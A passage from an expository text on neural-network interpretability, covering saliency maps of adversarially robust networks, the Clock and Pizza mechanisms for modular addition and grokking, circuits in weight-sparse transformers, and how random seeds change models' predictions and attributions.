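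The gradient experiments were described as "only exploratory", which seems right. The pictures show that gradients from robust models look meaningful to people, but an edge detector would also draw a convincing outline of a dog, and we would learn nothing about a classifier from it.

### Do the bright pixels matter?

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether pixels with larger gradients are more useful for classification. They ranked each image's pixels by gradient size, then made one dataset that kept only the top k% of pixels and another that kept only the bottom k%, setting all other pixels to zero. They trained a new network on each dataset and subtracted the bottom-k% accuracy from the top-k% accuracy. A positive difference means that the top-ranked pixels carried more usable information.

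For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative when k was below about 40%, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest. Ordinary fully connected networks did no better than a random ranking on Fashion MNIST but had a positive difference on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Robust networks had a positive difference on all four datasets, and a larger training ε increased it. With k at 20%, three other architectures on CIFAR-10 had differences of roughly −5, 2 and 1 percentage points after ordinary training, compared with about 15 after adversarial training.

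The pattern also held for gradients of the loss, so the arbitrary shift in softmax logits can't explain it. But the test measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the original network used. The new network could also learn from the shape of the mask. If a robust network's largest gradients trace the outline of a bird, the pattern of blank pixels reveals the bird even without the colours.

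To avoid these problems, Shah and colleagues built a dataset in which they knew which part of each image determined the label. Each BlockMNIST image has a block with a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label, and a block with a square pattern that is the same for both classes. The digit is equally likely to be above or below the pattern. Ordinary and robust networks were both 99.99% accurate, and blanking out the square pattern almost never changed a prediction.

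The ordinary networks' gradient maps nevertheless highlighted both blocks, while the robust networks' maps highlighted only the digit. When the researchers always put the digit at the top, the ordinary networks' maps also highlighted only the digit. The researchers concluded that the ordinary networks' gradients mark places where a digit could have been as well as the place where it is, and called this feature leakage. Integrated gradients, LRP and three other methods showed the same leakage.

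### A correct gradient can still mislead

Shah and colleagues illustrated the problem with a simpler dataset in which each input has ten features. One of the first five equals the label, −1 or +1, and the other nine are zero. The researchers proved that a very wide ordinary network can settle on a solution whose gradient is equally large at all five positions where the signal can appear and zero at the other five. In their experiments, ordinary training gave this result, but adversarial training with ε = 0.35 gave gradients that marked only the signal's actual position.

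Two formulas, which are not in the paper, reproduce the difference. The first is the sum x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5. The second is the same sum, but leaves out the part of each feature between −0.35 and 0.35, so 1 becomes 0.65 and 0.3 becomes 0. Suppose x3 = 1 and the other features are zero.

| | Plain sum | Sum that ignores small values |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 0.65 |
| Gradient for x1 to x5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 |
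| Worst output at ε = 0.35 | −0.75 | 0.30 |
| Output if the other four each become −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.65 |

Both functions classify every example correctly. Neither has any interactions, so they differ only in the shapes of their main effects. The plain sum's gradient accurately describes that function, since a small change in x1 does change the output. It misleads only readers who take it as a list of the features that produced this prediction.

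The last row shows why the robust map can't explain the ordinary model. Someone who used the second gradient to explain the plain sum would think that the other four features don't matter, but changing each of them by 0.3 reverses the plain sum's decision. Explaining a softmax classifier with a separately trained binary classifier has the same problem, except that here the entire network is different.

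The robust map is also limited, because its gradient for x1 is zero even though changing x1 from 0 to −1 would lower the robust output from 0.65 to 0 and leave the decision undetermined. A gradient describes the effect of small changes, which may not alter a robust network's output even when large ones do.

The BlockMNIST results therefore support the claim that a robust network's gradient is a better guide to what that network relied on for a given image than an ordinary network's gradient is. They don't justify using a robust network to explain an ordinary one, so a hospital that wants the clearer maps would also have to use the robust network for its diagnoses and accept any loss of accuracy.

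### Why robust gradients resemble images

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, propose an explanation based on the directions in which images vary. Most arrangements of pixels look like static, so realistic images occupy only a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible inputs. We can split the gradient at an image into a part along this surface and a part perpendicular to it. A small random change perpendicular to the surface, with length proportional to σ, alters the output by an average squared amount proportional to σ² times the squared length of the gradient's perpendicular part. A model therefore ignores small changes off the surface exactly when its gradient lies along the surface.

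For example, with the two copies of one feature from the additive-model section, the data always satisfy x1 = x2, so they lie on a line. Models with weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) make the same predictions on that line. Raising x1 by 0.1 and lowering x2 by 0.1 moves a point off the line and changes the first model's output by 0.1 but not the second's. As in ridge regression, a penalty on the squared gradient favours the even split, whose gradient is parallel to the line. This doesn't reduce accuracy, but shrinking the gradient along the line would, because the fit to the target depends on that part.

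Adversarial training with a limit on each coordinate penalizes the two models equally, as the lasso does. The experiments with Srinivas and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks used the Euclidean limit, which penalizes the even split less.

They also trained networks with gradient penalties and with random noise. They estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network which compresses and reconstructs images. They measured how image-like a gradient was by comparing it with the direction in which a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, would change the picture to make it more probable. As they strengthened the training for robustness, the networks first became less sensitive to changes off the surface, while their sensitivity along it stayed about the same, and the gradients became more image-like. With even stronger regularisation, the networks also stopped responding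 to changes along the surface. Accuracy then fell steeply and the gradients became less image-like again, so more robustness does not always improve explanations.

The comparison with a diffusion model shows that a gradient resembles natural images, but not that it identifies the pixels the network used. A further experiment tested this more directly by adding the letter "A" as a distractor to images of digits and putting noise on either the letter or the digit. Compared with noise on the digit, noise on the letter affected the ordinary network less and the robust network much less.

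The theory of Srinivas and colleagues also predicts that the ideal classifier's gradient doesn't highlight anything independent of the label. In data where waterbirds usually appear near water, the background carries information about the label, so even an ideal classifier's gradient may highlight the water. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training produces the required insensitivity off the surface.

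### Sparse maps and unstable maps

When the attacker can change each input coordinate by at most ε, adversarial training favours gradients with many zeros. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) analyses this effect for networks with one hidden layer. For small ε, any smooth function is nearly linear within the attacker's limit, so the largest change in the output is about ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives. A penalty on this sum favours zeros in the gradient, as the lasso penalty does in a model's coefficients.

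As the data and the network grow, and ε and the weight decay shrink at suitable rates, the trained networks provably approach a classifier that, among the most accurate ones, minimises the average sum of absolute derivatives plus a measure of the network's complexity. This result requires weight decay of comparable strength and applies to a close variant of adversarial training, but not to the original min-max objective for the usual losses.

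In their experiments, ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had sparser gradients as ε increased. Networks trained with a small ε had sparser gradients than ordinary ones and were about as accurate. One measure of sparsity counts derivatives below a fixed threshold, so it would rise even if training only shrank the whole gradient. But the Hoyer measure, which doesn't depend on the gradient's overall size, showed the same trend. As the linear example suggests, neither weight decay nor adversarial training with a Euclidean limit increased the Hoyer measure.

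Sparse explanation maps are easier to read, but Bhusal and colleagues found that they can be less stable. The researchers compared ordinary networks, adversarially trained networks, and adversarially trained networks with a block that blurs the internal feature maps. The Gini index measures how concentrated an explanation map is on a few pixels. Relative output stability compares the change in the explanation with the change in the logits when the input changes slightly, and lower values mean more stable explanations. The next table gives the results for plain gradients.

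| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | Gini index | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| | Relative output stability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gini index | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | Relative output stability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Gini index | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Relative output stability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

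By this measure, adversarial training made stability worse on all three datasets, though the maps became more stable when the researchers added random noise to the images. The two results are less contradictory than they seem. Adversarial training teaches a network to change its output less, and the measure divides by the change in the logits, so a robust network scores worse even if its explanation changes no more than before. The measure also uses relative changes in each pixel's score, which can be huge for the near-zero scores that make a map sparse. I take the result as a warning about sparse maps rather than as proof that robust networks have worse explanations.

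The ImageNette comparison is the least informative, because the adversarially trained network was only 12.2% accurate under attack and its maps were barely sparser.

Blurring improved the stability score on every dataset, but only from 2.55 to 2.54 on CIFAR-10. It also lowered ImageNette accuracy further, to 66.6%. In a study, 65 participants rated the blurred networks' maps as more sufficient and trustworthy, but such ratings don't measure whether the maps are faithful.

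### Interactions in robust networks

We should expect adversarial training to weaken high-order interactions, because an attacker can change all the features in an interaction at once. Suppose a model computes the product of k features, all equal to 1. An attacker who can lower each feature by ε reduces the output from 1 to (1−ε)^k. Dropout at rate ε shrinks a k-way product by the same factor. At ε = 0.1, a main effect falls to 0.9 and a four-way product to about 0.66.

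*A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) measured interactions in ordinary and robust versions of six image networks trained on ImageNet. It applied the masking formula to pairs of image regions and, like some of the dropout studies, defined an interaction's "order" as the number of other regions left visible. In an ordinary ResNet-18, attacks hardly changed the average interaction when fewer than half of the regions were visible, but lowered it from 0.01 to −0.059 when 95% were visible.

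Part of this contrast comes from the measurement. Masking a region also removes the attacker's changes to it, so when only 5% of the regions are visible, about 95% of the attack is gone. The paper attributes the sensitivity of high-order interactions to the larger number of altered regions in view. Comparing the orders therefore can't show that complex patterns are inherently more fragile.

Comparing the two kinds of network at the same order is safer, because the masks then hide the same amount of the attack in both. In the robust networks, low and middle orders accounted for a larger share of the attack's effect. As the visible surroundings changed, a pair's interaction also pushed the output in the same direction more consistently in robust networks, particularly at low orders. The paper's proposed explanation is that robust networks learn local patterns specific to one class, which an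 attacker can't easily reassemble into another class.

To test the role of high-order interactions, the researchers replaced random pixels in attacked images with the average of the surrounding pixels. For the ordinary ResNet-18, replacing 10% of the pixels corrected 19.62% of the wrong predictions, and replacing 30% corrected 44.14%. For the robust version, the figures were 22.46% and 39.18%. But replacing pixels also erases part of the attack, so a model without any interactions could recover in the same way.

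These measurements don't count how many features take part in an interaction, so they can't show whether a robust network is closer to additive than a standard one. Fitting an additive model to the predictions of both networks, as Enouen and Liu propose, would test this directly.

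## Modular addition and sparse transformers: how training selects the internal mechanism

Two networks can answer every question correctly and still compute the answers differently. To find out how, researchers have to look at internal features, which are the quantities a network computes from its inputs, and at how the network combines them. Small networks that do arithmetic are the best-understood case, and both their architecture and their regularisation affect which mechanism they learn. Researchers at OpenAI have since trained language models with almost all their weights at zero to make their mechanisms easier to understand.

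### Adding on a circle

The task is to add two whole numbers, a and b, modulo n, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing their sum by n. A 12-hour clock adds modulo 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock. The only features are a and b. If all pairs are equally likely, neither feature alone helps predict the answer, so the answer is a pure interaction with no main effects. For n = 2, the task is exclusive-or.

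Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 and worked out how it did so. The network learned an embedding (a list of numbers for each input) that arranges the inputs around several circles. On one circle, a becomes the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is the circle's frequency. The network then multiplies coordinates and combines the products:

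cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 10 and 3 become 300° and 90°. Their cosines are 0.5 and 0, and their sines are −0.87 and 1. The formulas give a cosine of 0.87 and a sine of 0.5, the values for 30°, or 1 o'clock.

For each possible answer c, the last layer computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 if c is correct and smaller otherwise. With only one frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. At frequency k = 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. At k = 35, the same answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores gives about 0.01 for the wrong answer and 2 for the correct one. The network used five frequencies.

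A weighted sum of these five cosines explained 95% of the variance of the logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss a lot, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. Four more networks with different random seeds used the same method, each with a different set of three or four frequencies.

### Weight decay and delayed generalisation

The network saw 30% of the possible pairs during training. It soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the others, and its accuracy on those approached 100% only after about 10,000 epochs. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

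The mechanism began to change long before the test accuracy did. Nanda and colleagues tracked the training loss after removing the five key frequencies from the logits. In the first 1,400 epochs, both this loss and the ordinary training loss fell, so the network was memorising pairs without using the circles. Over the next 8,000 epochs, the loss without the key frequencies rose while the ordinary training loss stayed flat, so the network was switching to the circles while still answering the training pairs correctly. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, training removed what was left of the memorised solution, and the test loss suddenly dropped. An explanation of how the network computes its answer to a training pair at epoch 1,000 would therefore be wrong at epoch 14,000, even though the answer is the same.

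Weight decay seems to drive the switch. Nanda and colleagues suggest that memorising needs more weight with every extra example, while the circle method needs a fixed amount, so weight decay eventually favours the circle method. Without regularisation, their networks did not generalise, and with stronger weight decay they generalised sooner. The amount of data also had a large effect. The next table gives results for a weight decay of 1.

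| Modulus | Share of pairs used | Training pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 30% | 843 | Never generalised |
| 113 | 20% | 2,554 | Did not generalise within 40,000 epochs |
| 113 | 30% | 3,831 | Generalised after a delay |
| 113 | 60% | 7,661 | Generalised immediately |
| 401 | 10% | 16,080 | Never generalised |
| 401 | 30% | 48,240 | Generalised immediately |

For each modulus, networks trained on more data were more likely to use the circles, as the explanation predicts. Raising the weight decay to 5 also made the networks with modulus 53 generalise. But 16,080 pairs were too few for modulus 401, so the weight-decay penalty on the circle method must grow with the modulus, presumably because the embedding has to place more inputs on the circles.

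The type of regularisation also affected the mechanism. Networks trained with dropout instead of weight decay also generalised, but they used five to nine frequencies rather than two to five. This agrees with the earlier evidence that dropout favours redundancy. Networks trained with a lasso penalty never generalised. Nanda and colleagues speculate that the circle method needs to spread its computation over many weights, which the lasso discourages. But they tried only three penalty strengths, and even the weakest may have been too strong for the network to learn anything general.

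### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this method the Clock and discovered a second one, which they called the Pizza. In a standard transformer, the attention layer averages the embeddings with weights that depend on the inputs, so it can multiply one function of the inputs by another. Zhong and colleagues also trained transformers with constant attention weights. The attention layer in these networks can only add the embeddings, and the networks learned the Pizza.

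The Pizza uses the same circles but takes the midpoint between the two inputs:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the direction of the line identifies the answer. Doubling the midpoint's angle gives w(a + b), whichever side of the centre the midpoint is on. For 10 and 3 on the 12-hour clock, the midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), which is at 15°, and doubling gives 30°.

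The network doubles the angle without multiplying the inputs. It uses the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos(2t), and it can build each absolute value from two ReLU units, which compute max(0, x).

The drawback is that the midpoint can be close to the centre, which makes all the scores small. For one circle, the scores for answer c are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

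| Sum on a 12-hour clock | Correct answer | Clock score of the correct answer | Pizza score of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 11 + 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 10 + 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the inputs are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre, so this circle gives no information. Zhong and colleagues used modulus 59, which has no exact opposites, but nearly opposite pairs still get weak scores. A Pizza network therefore needs several circles that fail on different pairs. When the researchers kept only one circle, accuracy fell to 32.8%.

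The Clock and the Pizza choose the same answers but give them different logits, so their outputs differ, unlike those of the three circuits for AND in the first section. If all inputs are equally likely, main effects account for none of the variance in a Clock's logit for a given answer, but about 18% under the Pizza formula. Shapley values reveal little about how either method works. In a Clock, for example, they always assign exactly half of the logit to each input.

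### Tests for the two algorithms

The first of Zhong and colleagues' two main tests compares the gradients of a logit with respect to the embeddings of a and b. In a Pizza, the logit depends only on the sum of the embeddings, so the two gradients are the same. In a Clock, the logit depends on products such as cos(wa)·cos(wb). The derivative of a product with respect to one factor is the other factor, so the gradients usually differ. The average cosine similarity of the gradients was 99% in a network with constant attention and 33% in one with ordinary attention.

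This test is weaker than it looks. Apart from a skip connection, a network with constant attention can only pass on the sum of the embeddings, so its gradients would be nearly equal whatever it then computed from that sum. Unequal gradients don't prove that a network multiplies, either, because it could apply a different linear map to each embedding before adding them.

The second test measures how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference a − b. The result is near 0 if the difference determines the logit, as in a Pizza, and closer to 1 if it doesn't matter. The two networks scored 0.17 and 0.85. This test examines something that the architecture doesn't guarantee, so it is better evidence. (It would be safer still to subtract the average logit first, to remove the arbitrary softmax shift.)

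After isolating one circle in the constant-attention network, the researchers also fitted both formulas to its logits. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the Clock formula 75%. The Clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance of even perfect Pizza logits, so the 75% doesn't mean that the network was partly a Clock. The 95% that Nanda and colleagues obtained with Clock formulas is well above 80%, which makes it too high for a pure Pizza.

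To see what determines the choice, Zhong and colleagues trained networks whose attention was a mixture of constant and ordinary attention. The Clock dominated when the share of ordinary attention was above a threshold, and the Pizza dominated below it. The threshold rose with network width, which they suggest is because extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention. Even with fully ordinary attention, they obtained a Pizza in a network of width 1,024 after several tries. In another network with ordinary attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then faded.

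Training can also leave behind structures that the final network hardly uses. One Pizza network had six circles in its embedding. Three of them were enough for 99.7% accuracy, while the other three alone gave only 16.7%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the weaker three formed early to compensate for the nearly opposite pairs, and that weight decay later made them unimportant. Someone who explained the network from its embedding alone would overestimate their role.

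They also conjecture that the main circles are "lottery tickets", parts of a network whose random starting weights give them an advantage. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) uses a lottery ticket mechanism to explain how circle features emerge in two-layer networks. It also gives an account of the whole course of grokking, from memorisation to delayed generalisation.

Clocks and Pizzas may not be the only algorithms these networks learn. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached full accuracy passed a test for circular embeddings, and among networks with two to four layers the share was 6% to 12%. Some of the others arranged the inputs along a line or a more complicated curve. However, the test requires each of the four main directions of the embedding to follow almost exactly one frequency, and a network that uses several frequencies with similar strength could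 fail because these directions mix them.

### One algorithm or several?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

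The theorem doesn't help directly with a prime modulus such as 59, which has no smaller factors. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use an approximate version of it. Each neuron follows a wave of one frequency and is active only for answers in one part of the corresponding circle. Neurons with other frequencies are active for other sets of answers, and the correct answer lies where these sets overlap.

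They prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For modulus 113, their formula gives four random frequencies at least a 50% chance of keeping every wrong answer's score 0.4 below the correct answer's. For modulus one million, twelve frequencies have at least a 50% chance of achieving a margin of 1.2. In their experiments on networks with learned embeddings, the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically.

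Replacing neurons with fitted waves also maintained accuracy across many settings in networks with one to four layers. In ordinary feed-forward networks, the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b was enough. In transformers, this sum worked well only for the first layer, and later layers also needed waves in a + b.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the same algorithm. McCracken and colleagues compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their data differently. This comparison helps explain how networks solve modular addition in general. It is less useful for predicting which input pairs are hard for a particular network, because the abstract algorithm doesn't imply that a Pizza network will have low confidence on nearly opposite inputs.

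Zhong and colleagues say that attention does the multiplication in a Clock. But if the first layer of neurons in such a network receives only a wave in a plus a wave in b, attention has multiplied very little. One could test this by fixing a trained Clock's attention weights at their averages. If its answers stayed correct and its scores stayed even, Clock and Pizza would be much more similar than Zhong and colleagues thought. If its accuracy fell sharply, attention would be doing something that no Pizza does.

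The claim of universality needs a test it could fail. McCracken and colleagues allow the active part of a circle to have almost any length, so showing that a neuron has one rules out very little. Their more specific claims are that neurons follow waves of one frequency and that networks need few frequencies. The first is best tested in networks that failed the circularity test. The second already has an exception, since networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding use about n/2 frequencies. McCracken and colleagues don't know why learned embeddings or extra layers reduce the number.

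### Training with most weights at zero

Language models have to represent far more than the two numbers in a modular addition problem. According to the superposition hypothesis, they represent more internal features than they have units by giving each feature a direction that involves several units. For example, two units can represent three features as directions 120° apart, but at least one unit then responds to all three. Looking at one unit at a time therefore reveals little about what the network is computing.

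To discourage this, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code with most of the weights at zero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first and usually lowered the share over the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 for the sparsest models. They also allowed only a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero. They left one part dense, a table that adjusts the prediction according to the previous token, so that the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs of tokens.

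Limiting the number of nonzero weights also influences which function training selects when several fit the data. In the two-bit example from the first section, gradient descent gave equal weights to x1, x2 and their product (AND). If only one weight can be nonzero, the model can be x1, x2 or AND, and all three fit the data equally well. Sparse weights therefore make a model easier to read, but not necessarily closer to additive.

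### Isolating and checking the circuits

A circuit is a small part of a network that can do a particular job alone. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks that require the model to choose between two next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could still do it. They trained an on-off switch for every unit, penalized the number left on, and held each switched-off unit at its average activation. They usually aimed for a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token.

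The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss, when both sets of circuits reached the same loss on the tasks. Circuit size here is the number of nonzero weights connecting the units left in the circuit. This measure puts dense models at a disadvantage because it counts even negligible weights. Removing individual weights as well as units from the dense circuits would make the comparison fairer.

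The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. The first neuron determines how much weight the second gets, so the two internal features combine by multiplication.

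The researchers also did the reverse experiment, switching off each circuit and leaving the rest of the network intact. Performance on the tasks fell severely. This check was necessary because the search had selected each circuit for doing its task alone, which couldn't show that the full model relied on it.

The most convincing evidence comes from a circuit that counts brackets to decide whether a list is nested. It detects opening brackets, averages the detections over the preceding text, and compares the average with a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted that unmatched brackets in an earlier comment would make the model treat a flat list as nested, and that a very long nested list would dilute the average and make the model treat it as flat. Both inputs caused the predicted errors, and the second did so in the complete sparse model. A merely plausible explanation would have been unlikely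 to predict such specific errors.

These are favourable examples. The researchers chose three circuits that seemed simple and spent about a day examining each in detail. For more complex tasks, many units still had several roles.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further and tries to explain single weights. It reports that this is possible for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, but not for a comparable share in dense ones. The paper also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable. If only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, 99.9% of the model's weights count as interpretable for that reason alone, so the share of nonzero weights that can be explained is more informative than the share of all weights.

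Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists both the size limit and the extra computation as open problems.

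### Does the explanation carry over to a dense model?

Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models to match the best dense ones in ability, so the value of their method depends partly on whether it can explain dense models. The modular addition results are a reason for caution, because two transformers that solve the same task perfectly can use different mechanisms just because one has constant attention. Sparse training is a much bigger change than making attention constant.

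There is some indirect evidence that sparse and dense models use similar mechanisms. Largely the same tokens are easy or hard for both to predict. Very long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that they use an average too, but long inputs could disrupt other mechanisms as well.

To test this more directly, the researchers trained a sparse model together with "bridges" to an existing dense model. At each layer, one bridge maps the dense model's activations to the sparse model's, and another maps them back. The training objective also favors matching the dense model's predictions when a computation starts in one model and finishes in the other.

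They then changed one unit in the sparse model and translated the change to the dense model. When they altered the unit for the type of quotation mark, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second task, which depends on whether a line begins with "while" or "return".

These results show that the dense model has a direction that influences the choice of quotation mark, roughly as the sparse model's explanation implies. They don't show that the dense model computes this direction as the sparse model does, or that it has no other way to produce the answer. The researchers chose the two units by hand. The sparse model had also been trained to match this dense model, so one trained independently would be weaker evidence about any dense model.

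Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models on narrow but important behaviour, such as deception or refusal, which would take less work than explaining everything a model does. The resulting circuits would need testing in the dense model. One test would keep only the dense directions that the bridges assign to the circuit, fix everything else at its average, and check whether the behaviour remains. The reverse test would remove those directions and leave the rest. If the behaviour remained without them, the dense model would have another mechanism for it that the sparse circuit doesn't describe.

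## Retraining the same network: how seeds and hyperparameters change explanations

In the modular addition experiments, networks with different random seeds used the same method but different frequencies. A random seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. In neural network training, it normally fixes the starting weights, the order of the training examples and the dropout masks. Developers have no reason to prefer one seed to another, but changing the seed can change which features an explanation ranks first. Changing a hyperparameter, a setting such as the learning rate that developers choose before training, can have the same effect.

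### The Rashomon set

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that many models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set contains the models whose error is within a tolerance ε of the best model's. With a small tolerance, it would include both of the additive COMPAS models that disagreed about race.

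*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviews 80 papers on the subject. It sorts developers' choices into deliberate, conventional and arbitrary ones. The seed is arbitrary because nobody knows its effect on the model until after training.

Models in a Rashomon set may predict different classes for some inputs, or predict the same class with different attributions, so the number of models in the set doesn't measure how much they differ. Both can happen with the two-bit dataset from the first section, which contains only (0,0) and (1,1). Gradient descent changes the weights of x1, x2 and x1·x2 by the same amount, so any differences between the trained weights come from the starting weights.

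| Starting weights | Trained weights | Output at (1,0) | Output at (1,1) | Shapley values at (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, −0.3, 0) | (0.63, 0.03, 0.33) | 0.63 | 1 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| (−0.3, 0.3, 0) | (0.03, 0.63, 0.33) | 0.03 | 1 | 0.2 and 0.8 |

Both models have zero error on the data, as do infinitely many others. With a cut-off of 0.5, they classify (1,0) differently. They put (1,1) in the same class, but for opposite reasons.

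The order of the examples doesn't matter here, because only one of them produces any error. Input dropout without rescaling would remove the effect of the starting weights, because the masked examples leave OR as the only solution.

### A hundred networks per setting

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, a September 2026 preprint still under review, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues tested which kinds of randomness matter in real networks. For each combination of five datasets and four batch sizes (the number of examples in each training step), they trained four pools of 100 networks, 8,000 in total. Within each pool, they varied only the starting weights, only the order of the data, only the dropout masks, or all three.

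The tabular datasets were ISOLET (617 acoustic measurements of spoken letters), Optical Digits (64 features) and Waveform (21 features). The networks trained on these were multilayer perceptrons (ordinary feed-forward networks) with two hidden layers. The networks trained on the image datasets, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, were ResNet-20s, a type of convolutional network. Every network was trained with a dropout rate of 0.5, even in the pools where all the networks had the same sequence of dropout masks.

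The next table gives the average test accuracy in percent, with its standard deviation over the 100 networks, for a batch size of 32.

| What varied | ISOLET | Optical Digits | Waveform | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 86.2 ± 1.6 | 95.4 ± 0.6 | 84.5 ± 1.3 | 86.7 ± 0.3 | 93.0 ± 0.2 |
| Data order | 86.4 ± 1.2 | 95.8 ± 0.3 | 83.2 ± 1.2 | 86.6 ± 0.3 | 92.9 ± 0.2 |
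| Dropout masks | 86.3 ± 0.9 | 95.8 ± 0.3 | 83.2 ± 1.0 | 86.8 ± 0.3 | 92.9 ± 0.2 |
| All three | 86.4 ± 1.5 | 95.4 ± 0.6 | 84.3 ± 1.2 | 86.7 ± 0.4 | 93.1 ± 0.2 |

A network counted as part of the Rashomon set if its test accuracy was within ε of the best network in its pool, for ten values of ε between 0.1 and 3 percentage points. On tabular data, varying the starting weights usually gave the smallest sets and varying the data order the largest. On Fashion-MNIST, almost the whole pool qualified even at small values of ε. Resampling suggested that pools of 100 networks were enough for a fairly stable estimate of the share that qualified, with a typical standard error of 3.2 percentage points, compared with 9.7 for pools of ten.

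These set sizes depend largely on how much the accuracies vary. If the accuracies are normally distributed, the best of 100 networks is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. On ISOLET, a tolerance of 3 points should then admit about 26 networks when the starting weights vary and about 80 when the dropout masks vary. The count therefore measures how similar the networks' accuracies are, and a source of randomness with no effect would produce 100 identical networks and the largest possible Rashomon set.

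### Predictions and attributions across the pools

Apicella and colleagues measured disagreement in predictions by ambiguity, the share of test inputs on which at least two networks in the Rashomon set predict different classes. On tabular data, ambiguity was highest when the starting weights varied, even though those sets were smaller. Adding networks to a set cannot lower its ambiguity, so the comparison if anything understates the effect of the starting weights. Varying all three sources together gave results similar to those from varying the starting weights alone.

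Ambiguity, the share of images on which at least one network in the set disagrees with another, reached about 50% on CIFAR-10 and was typically below 20% on Fashion-MNIST. Retraining a network once changes fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 predictions. Two networks that are each 86.7% accurate can disagree on at most 26.6% of the images, because at least one of them is wrong whenever they disagree. Ambiguity can be much higher because it counts disagreements between any two networks in the set.

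For attributions, the study compared pairs of networks that predicted the same class for the same input. It measured how many of the top 5%, 10%, 20% or 25% of features the two explanations shared. The explanations came from plain gradients, integrated gradients, LRP and occlusion, which covers parts of the input and measures the change in the output. On tabular data, the overlap was generally lowest when the starting weights varied, alone or together with all the other sources of randomness. On images, the overlap differed less between sources of randomness, and a wider tolerance hardly changed it.

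Apicella and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say why images behaved differently, because the image networks also had a different architecture. One of their suggestions is that accidental overlap is more likely on CIFAR-10, where the top 10% contains about 307 values, than on tabular data, where it contains only a few. That can't be right as stated, because two random selections of 10% share 10% of their features on average, however many features there are.

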